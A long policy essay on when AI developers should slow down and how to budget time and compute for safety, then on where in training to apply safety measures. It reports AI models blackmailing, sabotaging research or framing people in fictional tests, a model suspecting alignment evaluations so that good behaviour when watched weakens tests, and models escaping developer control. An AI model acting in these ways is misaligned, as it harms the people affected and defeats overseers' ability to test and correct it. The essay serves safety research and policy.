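In this scenario, the chance to study better models is not enough to justify waiting. Waiting lowers the risk noticeably only if early knowledge also goes out of date, and even then by three percentage points. The scenario starts with AI that can automate software engineering, which the models of 2023 could not do, so these figures do not refute the view Amodei held that year. If almost none of the knowledge gained from those models would have applied to today's, a pause then would have achieved very little.

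A weakness of Amodei's argument is that next year's models will be better to study too, so the same reasoning could justify waiting forever. He avoids this problem by forecasting that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, which means his case for acting now depends on that forecast as much as on the quality of the models.

Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replies to Amodei's November follow-up essay. He doubts that researchers, even with AI to help them, are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United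 States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Others object to slowing down at all. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded to the proposal by saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese side called it a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Each government's response gives the other a reason not to slow down.

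Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the slowdown. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without losing their commercial advantage. A shared slowdown would benefit whichever company was leading at the time, whether or not the danger was real. This is a good reason to let someone other than the leader decide when to slow down, but it isn't evidence for or against the timing Amodei proposed.

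The two sides may also mean different things by a slowdown. Dean Ball, who signed July's statement on pacing, says in a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Lifland wants AI research to stop. A government could therefore agree to "slow down" in a way that satisfies Ball without addressing Lifland's main worry.

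### Waiting until the system exists

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case for a late pause. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone alive today will eventually die without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If the only alternative were never to launch, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 is a little over 40.

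If safety improves with time, however, it may be better to wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which safety work lowers the launch risk. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

At that point, the lives that another year of safety work would save no longer make up for the people who would die while waiting. Bostrom's formula gives these waits:

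| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 25% | none | 2.8 years | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 75% | 7.9 years | 13.2 years | 4.5 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the danger is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety hardly improves, waiting achieves too little, and if it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough.

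Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. Before AGI exists (his Phase 1), researchers can study only its predecessors, so he expects moderate progress. Once it exists but nobody has deployed it widely, he expects a "safety windfall", because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. He divides this later period into four parts:

- Phase 2a, weeks to months of very rapid progress
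- Phase 2b, about a year of fast progress
- Phase 2c, several years at roughly the earlier rate
- Phase 2d, very slow progress from then on

In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years after AGI becomes available. In several, it is best to reach AGI sooner than we otherwise would. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom's preference for a late pause contradicts Gan's for an early one mainly because they count different dangers. In Gan's scenario, a paused model can still escape its developer's control. Bostrom's main calculations assume that AI is dangerous only once it is launched, so people who die during the pause die of other causes. When he instead assumes that near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous and the death rate doubles, the best pause becomes modestly shorter. The break-in at Hugging Face supports Gan because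 it happened during an evaluation. Business Standard reports that the models involved had fewer safeguards than deployed ones. A late pause is a much better plan for a developer that can securely contain an unreleased model.

Bostrom also counts only people alive now. In the online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he meant to add an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, which would include future generations, but left it out for length. His earlier work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile when future generations count. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Even if one shares Bostrom's values, moving quickly towards advanced AI makes sense only if developers can pause once they reach it.

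In a simpler model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) considers the survival of humanity as a whole. He weighs the one-off risk of the transition to superintelligence against the background risk that something else destroys civilisation. The best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the yearly background risk. If the transition has a 90 percent chance of going well and another year's research would raise this to 91.8 percent, a proportional gain of 2 percent, then waiting is right as long as the yearly background risk is below 2 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk, and that giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce the danger because they may launch earlier.

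### A lead is spent only once

A developer that is ahead can slow down until its rivals catch up without falling behind them. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator, ends by itself and is unlikely to become permanent. But he notes that it is unclear who leads now, and that the lead is only a few months. Gan considers countries, using the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stopped moving.

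A developer that is months ahead of its rivals can slow down by only that many months before one of them catches up. If it uses up its lead early, it may know more about safety near the end of the race, but it cannot pause to investigate an alarming test result without letting a rival pass. Saving the lead until late keeps that option open and gives rivals less time to exploit the delay before the race ends. But the lead can disappear before the developer uses it, if a rival makes a breakthrough or someone steals a model.

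A developer that pauses early and then speeds up to regain the lost time loses some of the safety it gained. It could move faster after the pause because computing power grows in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start leaves a 15 percent risk if the developer then returns to its old pace. A similar pause that begins six weeks later leaves a 20 percent risk if the developer returns to its full share of capability research and so moves faster than before. Bostrom lists the same problem among the ways a pause can backfire, since chips and algorithms may improve during the pause and produce a sudden jump when development resumes.

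An early pause can also use up political support. If it comes before the danger is visible, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse a later one. Bostrom adds that even an unsuccessful call for a pause can discredit those who made it if no catastrophe follows. Someone who staked all their credibility on a pause in 2023 might have found fewer listeners in 2026. When two rivals are equally matched, neither has a lead it can use to slow down, but Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

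### Planning to slow down later

A plan to slow down late is of little use if the developer doesn't carry it out, and a delay of a few months can make a pause worse than no pause. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause starting in month 12 lowers the risk from 75 to 52 percent. Starting in month 15 lowers it only to 67 percent, and starting in month 17 raises it to 90 percent, because the developer spends a year with a very dangerous model running. By then, the developer would have to stop using the model as well as stop developing it.

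The temptation to postpone slowing down is likely to be strongest at the end of the race. A critic of July's pacing statement, also quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares it to telling children on 19 December, with the presents already under the tree, to wait until February. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points to Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Boeing's managers had not planned to be careless, but they faced a deadline and a rival, as AI executives will.

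Bostrom describes a similar weakness in people who put off something unpleasant. A swimmer who balks at cold water thinks "not today", and thinks the same the next day. He uses this to explain how a temporary ban on superintelligence could last for ever, but an executive can postpone a pause in the same way, because each week's delay looks less harmful than stopping now.

A trigger agreed beforehand makes this harder. OpenAI had defined a "critical" level of hacking ability before its Astra model reached it. In August 2026, the company said it had slowed scaling, partly because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach that level, and it later concluded that Astra had. So the trigger had some effect, though OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. A trigger also has to leave time to respond. If a board needs two months to agree on a pause, and the pause must begin by month 15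 to do much good, the warning has to come by month 13, when most of the danger in Gan's scenario is still ahead and the models may look manageable.

### Learning from use

Some safety knowledge comes from watching people use AI, so a developer that holds a product back learns less. Much of the argument for delay instead assumes that safety knowledge comes from research. Gan's scenario allows for learning from users by assuming that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, for example because the developer studies models already in use. A pause that gives all computing power to customers would therefore still produce safety knowledge, but at half the usual speed.

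Economists have studied how fast society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for gradual adoption, and Gans (2025) argues for faster use. The best pace depends on where the information comes from and whether people can undo the damage. Suppose a faulty product injures one person for every 10,000 months of use. With 1,000 users, the first injury comes after ten months on average, and with 100,000 users, after about three days. If the maker notices the first injury at once and withdraws the product, wide release reveals the fault much sooner without injuring more people. If the maker takes a month to notice, the wide release injures about ten more people, while the narrow one probably injures no more.

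Fast adoption is therefore a good way to discover frequent, visible and reversible harms, but not to discover whether an AI system will escape human control, because society may be unable to act on what it learns.

When nobody knows which kind of harm to expect, a regulator can adjust a speed limit as evidence arrives. Gan cites a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers. Bostrom reaches a compatible conclusion with a model of safety tests, in which the risk from a new system is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50 percent. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. One pass lowers the expected risk to 20 percent, and three passes in a row lower it to 9 percent, even if nobody improves the system in between. Bostrom's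 best policy therefore launches sooner after passes and later after failures, instead of on a fixed date.

Such a policy requires tests that a dangerous system cannot pass by behaving well only when watched. It is doubtful that current models can be tested this way. In a British government test published in December 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. If a system behaves better when it suspects a test, three passes are much weaker evidence than calculated, and raising the speed limit after each pass could speed up development at the wrong moment.

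## Budgeting the delay and compute that a safety target needs

A developer that slows down usually promises to keep the danger below some level and not to fall so far behind that a rival takes the lead. Slow safety research makes it harder to keep both promises, because making the models safe enough may take longer than the developer's lead allows. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates when a developer can keep both promises and how much its customers lose as a result.

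### The cap and the deadline

Gan bases both limits on *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project. Under the rule the Project prefers, outside assessors would estimate the risk each company creates and the government would cap that risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The Project admits that this is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

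The deadline reflects their estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stopped moving, so no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. A developer that falls more than 12 months behind partway through and then catches up still breaks the promise, because the rival could have overtaken it in the meantime.

Gan applies these limits to his takeoff scenario, which lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. He caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. At full speed, the hazard passes the cap in month 13 and reaches 1.20 a month at the end. If it stayed at that level, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent.

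A cap on monthly risk limits the total risk only loosely. Thirty months at the cap give a cumulative hazard of 1.48, or a 77 percent risk, which is slightly more than the risk at full speed. Suppose a developer goes at full speed until it reaches the cap, then slows just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power to safety research. It finishes a year late and still runs a 64.5 percent risk, because it spends many months at the cap.

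### How much safety research the cap requires

The minimum amount of safety research follows from a few steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month just by operating. That is 57 times the cap, so safety research must halve the hazard 5.8 times.
2. With the usual 5 percent of computing power, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Using all the computing power makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because returns diminish and some learning needs no dedicated computing power. At that speed, each halving takes 2.9 months.
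3. The developer therefore needs at least 5.84 × 2.94 = 17.2 months of full-time safety research.
4. It has 30 months, the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows.
5. Both promises are therefore impossible to keep if safety research is less than 17.2/30 = 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

If research were half as productive as assumed, the minimum would be 34.4 months. The developer would then have to accept a delay of more than 16 months or a cap of at least 0.082 a month.

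By the same arithmetic, each halving of the cap adds 2.9 months of research, so a cap ten times as strict needs at least 27 months. That cap also requires research to be at least 0.9 times as productive as assumed. Likewise, if assessors estimate the final model's hazard at half its true value, the developer will do 2.9 months too little research.

A developer that believes the danger is smaller needs less time. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent and the cap stayed the same, the final model's hazard would be 12 times the cap. The minimum would then be 10.5 months, and research would need to be only 0.35 times as productive as assumed. If the government lowered the cap in proportion to the danger, however, research would still need to be 0.57 times as productive as assumed.

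### Learning first and developing afterwards

The minimum of 17.2 months leaves no computing power for development. To show that a developer can keep both promises in practice, Gan describes a two-stage plan. For the first year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and does not improve its models. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

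In the second stage, the developer can do more safety research without reducing the compute used for capability research, because its computing power doubles every six months. After a year it has four times as much, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent can go to safety research.

This plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. This threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because development creates step risk as well as state risk. In the scenario, the two risks are equal at full pace, so the developer must halve the hazard one more time. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not determine whether any plan would work.

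At a productivity of 0.69, learning first leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. At the assumed productivity, it leaves a 2 percent risk, compared with 64.5 percent for a developer that has the same cap and deadline but waits until it reaches the cap. Part of this difference comes from also using the customers' computing power, but much of it comes from doing the research before the models become dangerous.

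Under the plan, customers get nothing for the first 30 months. They lose only 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years, because growing computing power and better models make the later years worth much more. The five-year figure therefore understates their sacrifice. A company like Anthropic probably could not afford such a plan. Its five largest computing contracts would cost about $258 billion over 30 months once the suppliers deliver, more than the roughly $237 billion it has in cash.

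If the developer can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, it can give up less service. It learns for only 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. This plan reduces services by about half over the first two years and by 4.1 percent over five years, and it leaves an 8 percent risk.

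The plan to learn first depends on early knowledge still applying to the final models. If half of it no longer did, research would have to be 1.07 times as productive as assumed for the plan to work, even if all the spare computing power went to safety.

### Taking the computing power from customers or from research

A less drastic plan moves only part of the computing power to safety, so the developer must choose where to take it from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. At the start, capability research has 50 percent of computing power, customers have 45 percent and safety has 5 percent. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If all the extra computing power comes from customers at a constant rate,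 safety's share rises to 14.8 percent.

At that point, moving one more percentage point of computing power to safety has these effects:

| Source of the computing power | Cumulative hazard removed | Services customers lose | Hazard removed per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use everything it frees at the end | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
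| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

Taking computing power from capability research removes more hazard, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new model. But customers wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for the computing power that the developer can offer them once development is finished and capability research no longer uses it.

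The better source of computing power therefore depends on how much of the total customers could use at the end. If they could use more than 63.5 percent, taking it from them now sacrifices less for the same reduction in hazard; if they could use less than that, taking it from capability research does.

This threshold rises as customers give up more, because each remaining unit of their computing power becomes more valuable. If they may lose more than about 30 percent of their services, taking computing power from capability research sacrifices less, even if they could use everything it frees. The threshold also depends on Gan's assumption that customers need four times the computing power to get twice the value. If the value of extra computing power falls off much faster than that, taking it from capability research sacrifices less in every case.

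Taking computing power from capability research also causes less delay whenever that research uses more than 64 percent of the total. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra computing power for safety from capability research. However, the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so capability research itself may be below the threshold. The best source of computing power for safety can also change from year to year. Anthropic's figure was 62 percent in 2025, and estimates for OpenAI fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025.

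This comparison counts only what customers lose. A developer worried about rivals has another reason to take the computing power from customers, because doing so does not delay its models.

### Spending early

If customers supply the computing power at a constant rate, the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent. The same total sacrifice lowers the risk further if the developer makes most of it early. In one schedule, safety research gets 26 percent of computing power for the first 12 months and 5 percent for the last six, which lowers the risk to 52 percent. A more detailed schedule starts with over a third and falls to 5 percent by month 15, which lowers the risk to 51 percent. If the risk at full speed is only 25 percent, this schedule lowers it to 14 percent.

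Early safety research protects people from nearly all of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less when it is done early, because the developer has less computing power and its models are less useful then. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower the risk by less than another percentage point at this budget.

The AI Futures Project expects time late in the takeoff period to be more valuable, because smarter AIs can then help with alignment and governance. In Gan's model, that help could justify a later schedule only if it made safety research more than 3.2 times as productive by the end as at the start.

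Moving computing power without a delay does not meet the cap. Under the schedule that starts at 26 percent, the hazard reaches about 0.62 a month at the end, more than 12 times the cap. To meet the cap without a delay, the developer would have to spend at least 17.2 of the 18 months entirely on safety research, leaving almost no time for development.

### The productivity nobody has measured

All of these results depend on how much hazard a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a cap would lower the risk to about 40 percent. A modest change in that judgment would have a large effect on the budget. If the forecasters had said 30 percent, the inferred productivity of safety research would be about a third higher, and if they had said 50 percent, it would be 30 percent lower.

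Weak safety research can turn a cap into an open-ended delay. These are the results for a developer that slows down only when it reaches the cap, assuming the models are as dangerous as before:

| Productivity compared with Gan's assumption | Delay needed | Risk with the cap | Risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 12 months | 64.5% | 75% |
| Half | 33 months | 88% | 94% |
| A quarter | 76 months | 98.6% | 97.9% |

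In the last case, the cap makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, because a lower hazard lasts for so many more months.

A cap on risk leaves the length of the delay uncertain, so a developer that cannot risk a longer delay can instead fix the shares of its computing power that go to capability research and safety. With 7.7 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety, it finishes 12 months late however productive the safety research is. The risk then depends on that productivity, falling from 75 to about 16 percent at the assumed level. If the research achieved nothing, the risk would instead rise by about five percentage points.

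Better evidence would have to show how much a piece of safety work lowers the hazard and how much of that protection carries over to stronger models. Assessors could estimate a model's hazard with and without a new safety measure, ideally without knowing which version they were examining. To test whether the protection carries over, a developer could try one model's safety methods on its successor before adapting them and see how well they still worked. The developer would also have to record how much compute the safety work took. Anthropic's estimate that safety accounts for 6 percent of its research compute is based on best-effort labels.

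These studies would still depend on judgment. Nobody can count catastrophes caused by loss of control, so assessors have to work from tests and near misses, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to press assessors to find less risk. But a regulator does not need an exact figure, because evidence that productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value would show that a developer can keep both promises in Gan's scenario.

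AI that does safety research could raise productivity well above the assumed value. Even then, the amount of time those AIs have matters, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out.

### When safety research also advances capability

The calculation for learning first assumes that safety research does nothing to make models more capable. The AI Futures Project thinks most research will probably be a mixture of safety and capability work. Its forecasts assume that using 25 percent of computing power for safety advances capability as much as using another 5 percent for capability research. Gan also uses this ratio of one fifth when he tests this assumption.

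At that ratio, a year of nothing but safety research would no longer hold the models at their starting level. The speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the share of computing power that advances capability, and that share would fall only from its normal 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.51 to 0.2. The developer would therefore still move at √(0.2/0.51) = 63 percent of its full speed, and its models could become dangerous before it had learned enough. The benefit of a less extreme pause, which moves only the computing power for capability research to safety, falls from 55 percentage points to 49.

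The overlap also makes it harder to choose fixed shares in advance. Gan compares a developer that must commit to constant shares with one that already knows how safety research works. When safety research does not advance capability, not knowing its productivity raises the risk by at most 0.28 percentage points in his main scenario, and by at most 1.13 points when he varies its assumptions. When safety research also advances capability, the increase in the main scenario can reach 5.9 points, even at the smallest budget he compares.

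Most of that loss is a missed opportunity. If safety research also speeds up development, customers get better models sooner, so the developer could give more computing power to safety without exceeding the limit on what customers lose. A developer that doesn't know about this benefit will do too little safety research. Learning whether safety work advances capability therefore helps it divide its computing power more than a better estimate of productivity would, but it needs both to decide whether it can promise to meet the cap.

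The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent, which is small enough to be acceptable even if all of it went to capability research. Developers would publish the results and most of the code. The share would rise towards 25 percent only if the work produced safety progress without advancing capability too much.

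## Choosing when in a model's development to apply a safety measure

A developer that has set aside time and computing power for safety must still decide where in a model's development to use them. Development starts with a collection of text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict that text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Later training, by fine-tuning on example answers and by reinforcement learning, shapes how it behaves. The developer then tests the model, puts it to work inside the company, releases it and monitors what it does. A safety measure is possible at every stage, at a different price and with different limits:

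| Stage | What a measure costs | What it can still change | What it comes too late for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the text | Little computing power, but a new training run if the choice is wrong | What the model knows | Models already in use |
| Pretraining | Extra text, and a new run if it fails | What the model associates with AI and with harm | Whatever it has already learned |
| Later training | Little, and the developer can redo it | How the model behaves | Knowledge, which fine-tuning can bring back |
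| Testing before internal use | A short delay to the company's research | Whether staff and AI agents use the model | Incidents during training and testing |
| Release | Postponed revenue | Who gets access, and with which safeguards | Incidents in internal use |
| Monitoring in use | Extra computing power for every task | Single actions, and whether the model stays in service | Harm before an alert, and copies of public weights |

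### Keeping knowledge out or taking it out

A developer that doesn't want its model to help with biological weapons can remove the relevant text before training, or try to suppress the knowledge afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their stricter filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a warning list, about 8 percent of the total. A more careful method, in which a small classifier reads the flagged documents before any are dropped, takes less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

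The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, while attackers usually need only several hundred steps to undo safeguards added later in training. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the original training text, so a well-funded attacker could train on much more. Filtering did not worsen the models' performance on unrelated tasks.

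Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, helped with this. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text while repeatedly pushing the models away from predicting the unwanted material, using medical knowledge as the example. An attacker had to train a one-billion-parameter model on more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone to bring it up to the level of an unfiltered model. The method made models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were supposed to learn, though this trade-off improved with model size.

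The same durability means that a developer that mistakenly suppressed a useful part of medicine would have as much trouble restoring it as an attacker would. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Anthropic studied a possible way around this, which is to confine dual-use knowledge to particular modules of a model. The developer can switch these modules on or off, so it would not need a new training run if it changed its mind about who should have the knowledge.

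### Starting safety data at different points of pretraining

Filtering works for knowledge contained in identifiable documents. It is hard to see which documents a developer could remove to stop a model from lying, so developers usually try to shape behaviour by adding text instead. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to add it. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, beginning with harmless text only. They added safety data at the very start, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or not at all. This data consisted of harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and, in some versions, harmful text with a warning marker.

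The best time to introduce safety data depended on how the finished model produced its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20 or 60 percent gave the safest models. Sam and colleagues also tried a search method that discards draft answers when the model itself predicts the warning marker. With that method, using safety data from the very start generally worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker means. However, when attackers optimised a string of text against each model, starting at 20 or 60 percent was better even with the search method.

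The researchers also fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which can weaken safety training even though it is unrelated to safety. With ordinary sampling, models that first received safety data around 20 percent of the way through training best retained their safety after this fine-tuning. Adding safety data early did not visibly reduce ability. Average accuracy on standard tests was 37.2 percent when safety data was included from the beginning, 36.7 percent when it was introduced at 20 percent, 35.6 percent when it was introduced at 60 percent, and 36.1 percent without any safety data.

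An earlier start also meant more safety data, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. Sam and colleagues reasonably reply that the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest. The models are also far smaller than frontier models.

Sam and colleagues found that models trained only on harmless text were the least safe straight after pretraining. They tested whether a model complies with harmful requests, which it may fail to recognise if its training data never discussed harm. This does not contradict the case for filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues tested for dangerous knowledge instead. A developer can act on both results by removing narrow technical knowledge from the training data and keeping general discussion of harm, with explanations.

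### Whether early training survives later training

Text about AI in a model's training data may also affect how the model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added invented documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and misaligned behaviour on their tests fell from 45 to 9 percent. Documents about badly behaved AI increased it. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

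OpenAI tried these documents on a larger model and got a disappointing result. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. Between pretraining and reasoning training, one version was trained on 340 million tokens about AI behaving well, another on the same amount about AI behaving badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

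On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In realistic conversations, the versions with good and bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version with neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests that training on the subject at all may have mattered more than whether the AI in the documents behaved well or badly. It also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents may have come too late.

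Anthropic had more success. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. One model's rate of blackmail in a fictional test scenario fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning.

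A difference in the two companies' later training may explain the conflict. Anthropic's reinforcement learning in that experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Anthropic's documents also differed from OpenAI's in explaining the reasons for good behaviour at length. Early lessons may fade unless later training reinforces them, so a developer that plans a lot of reinforcement learning for capability should not rely on early documents alone.

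The documents a model is trained on early can also change what it learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of intended rules, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. A team that adjusts only the fine-tuning may therefore be working on the wrong stage.

### Fixes that come late

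When testers find a fault in a nearly finished model, developers can train it on similar situations paired with the right response. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on models that sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. Fine-tuning a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar situations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent.

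Examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered the rate to 3 percent, and 85 million tokens of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent. The researchers got the same result with 3 million tokens of different data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. The quality of the advice mattered, since the rate was 19 percent when they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

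The advice also improved behaviour on a broader audit, but training on near-copies of the test did not. Training on near-copies can be harmful, because it removes the warning sign and leaves most of the fault in place. Anthropic used near-copies to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

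The success of the advice data shows that late training is not always shallow. But Anthropic found that dataset only after trying many others, and a team a week from launch would probably have stopped at the near-copies. Even with more time, a team might not succeed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He leads this work at Anthropic and was writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results.

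A board should therefore assume that a late fix covers little beyond the cases the testers found, unless there is evidence that it covers more. The developer can check by keeping some tests out of training and running them after the fix. If the model improves only on the tests that prompted the fix, the fault is probably still there.

### When the early measure is cheaper

An early measure that turns out to be wrong may require a new training run. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. To estimate the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations, suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. The run then takes 69 million chip-hours, or about a month on 100,000 chips, and costs about $200 million. If releasing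 the model a month late costs another $800 million, the total is $1 billion.

The other figures are invented. Filtering the text costs $2 million, has a 10 percent chance of forcing a new run and leaves a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in use. A late safeguard costs $5 million, including revisions, and leaves a 20 percent chance of failure. If a failure costs L million dollars, the expected costs in millions are:

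early: 2 + 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.05L = 102 + 0.05L

late: 5 + 0.20L

The early measure is cheaper when 0.15L is more than 97, so when a failure would cost more than about $650 million.

| Cost of a failure | Expected cost, early measure | Expected cost, late measure |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $112 million | $45 million |
| $2 billion | $202 million | $405 million |
| $10 billion | $602 million | $2,005 million |

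The chance of having to start again matters most. If it were 30 percent instead of 10, a failure would have to cost about $2 billion before the early measure was worth its cost. A trial on a small model that lowered the chance from 30 to 10 percent would save $200 million on average, far more than the few million dollars it might cost. But small trials can give misleading results, as OpenAI found with the documents.

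The hazard externality can also reverse the choice. If a failure causes $5 billion in damage and the developer pays for only $500 million of it, the developer expects to pay $127 million with the early measure and $105 million with the late one. It will choose the late one, although the early one would save everyone combined about $650 million.

The late safeguard is even weaker when a model's weights are public, because anyone can remove it by fine-tuning and the developer cannot recall the copies. If the late safeguard had a 90 percent chance of failing, the early measure would be worth its cost whenever a failure cost more than about $114 million.

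A developer can also use both measures. If they failed independently, only 1 percent of cases would get past both, and the expected cost at $2 billion per failure would drop to $127 million. Assuming independence is optimistic, because O'Brien and colleagues found an attack that defeated their combined defences.

### Testing before internal use

A test just before public release protects customers, but by then the developer may have been using the model for months. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions the company saw during evaluations and in its own use of Claude.

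Internal use can be more dangerous than public use because the model works on the company's own systems, including the code for its successors. Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running in August. If that many copies of a new model worked for two months before the release tests, they would do 1.8 million agent-days of work. A bad test result could stop the release, but it could not undo a theft of the weights, and any faulty code in the next model would stay there until someone found it.

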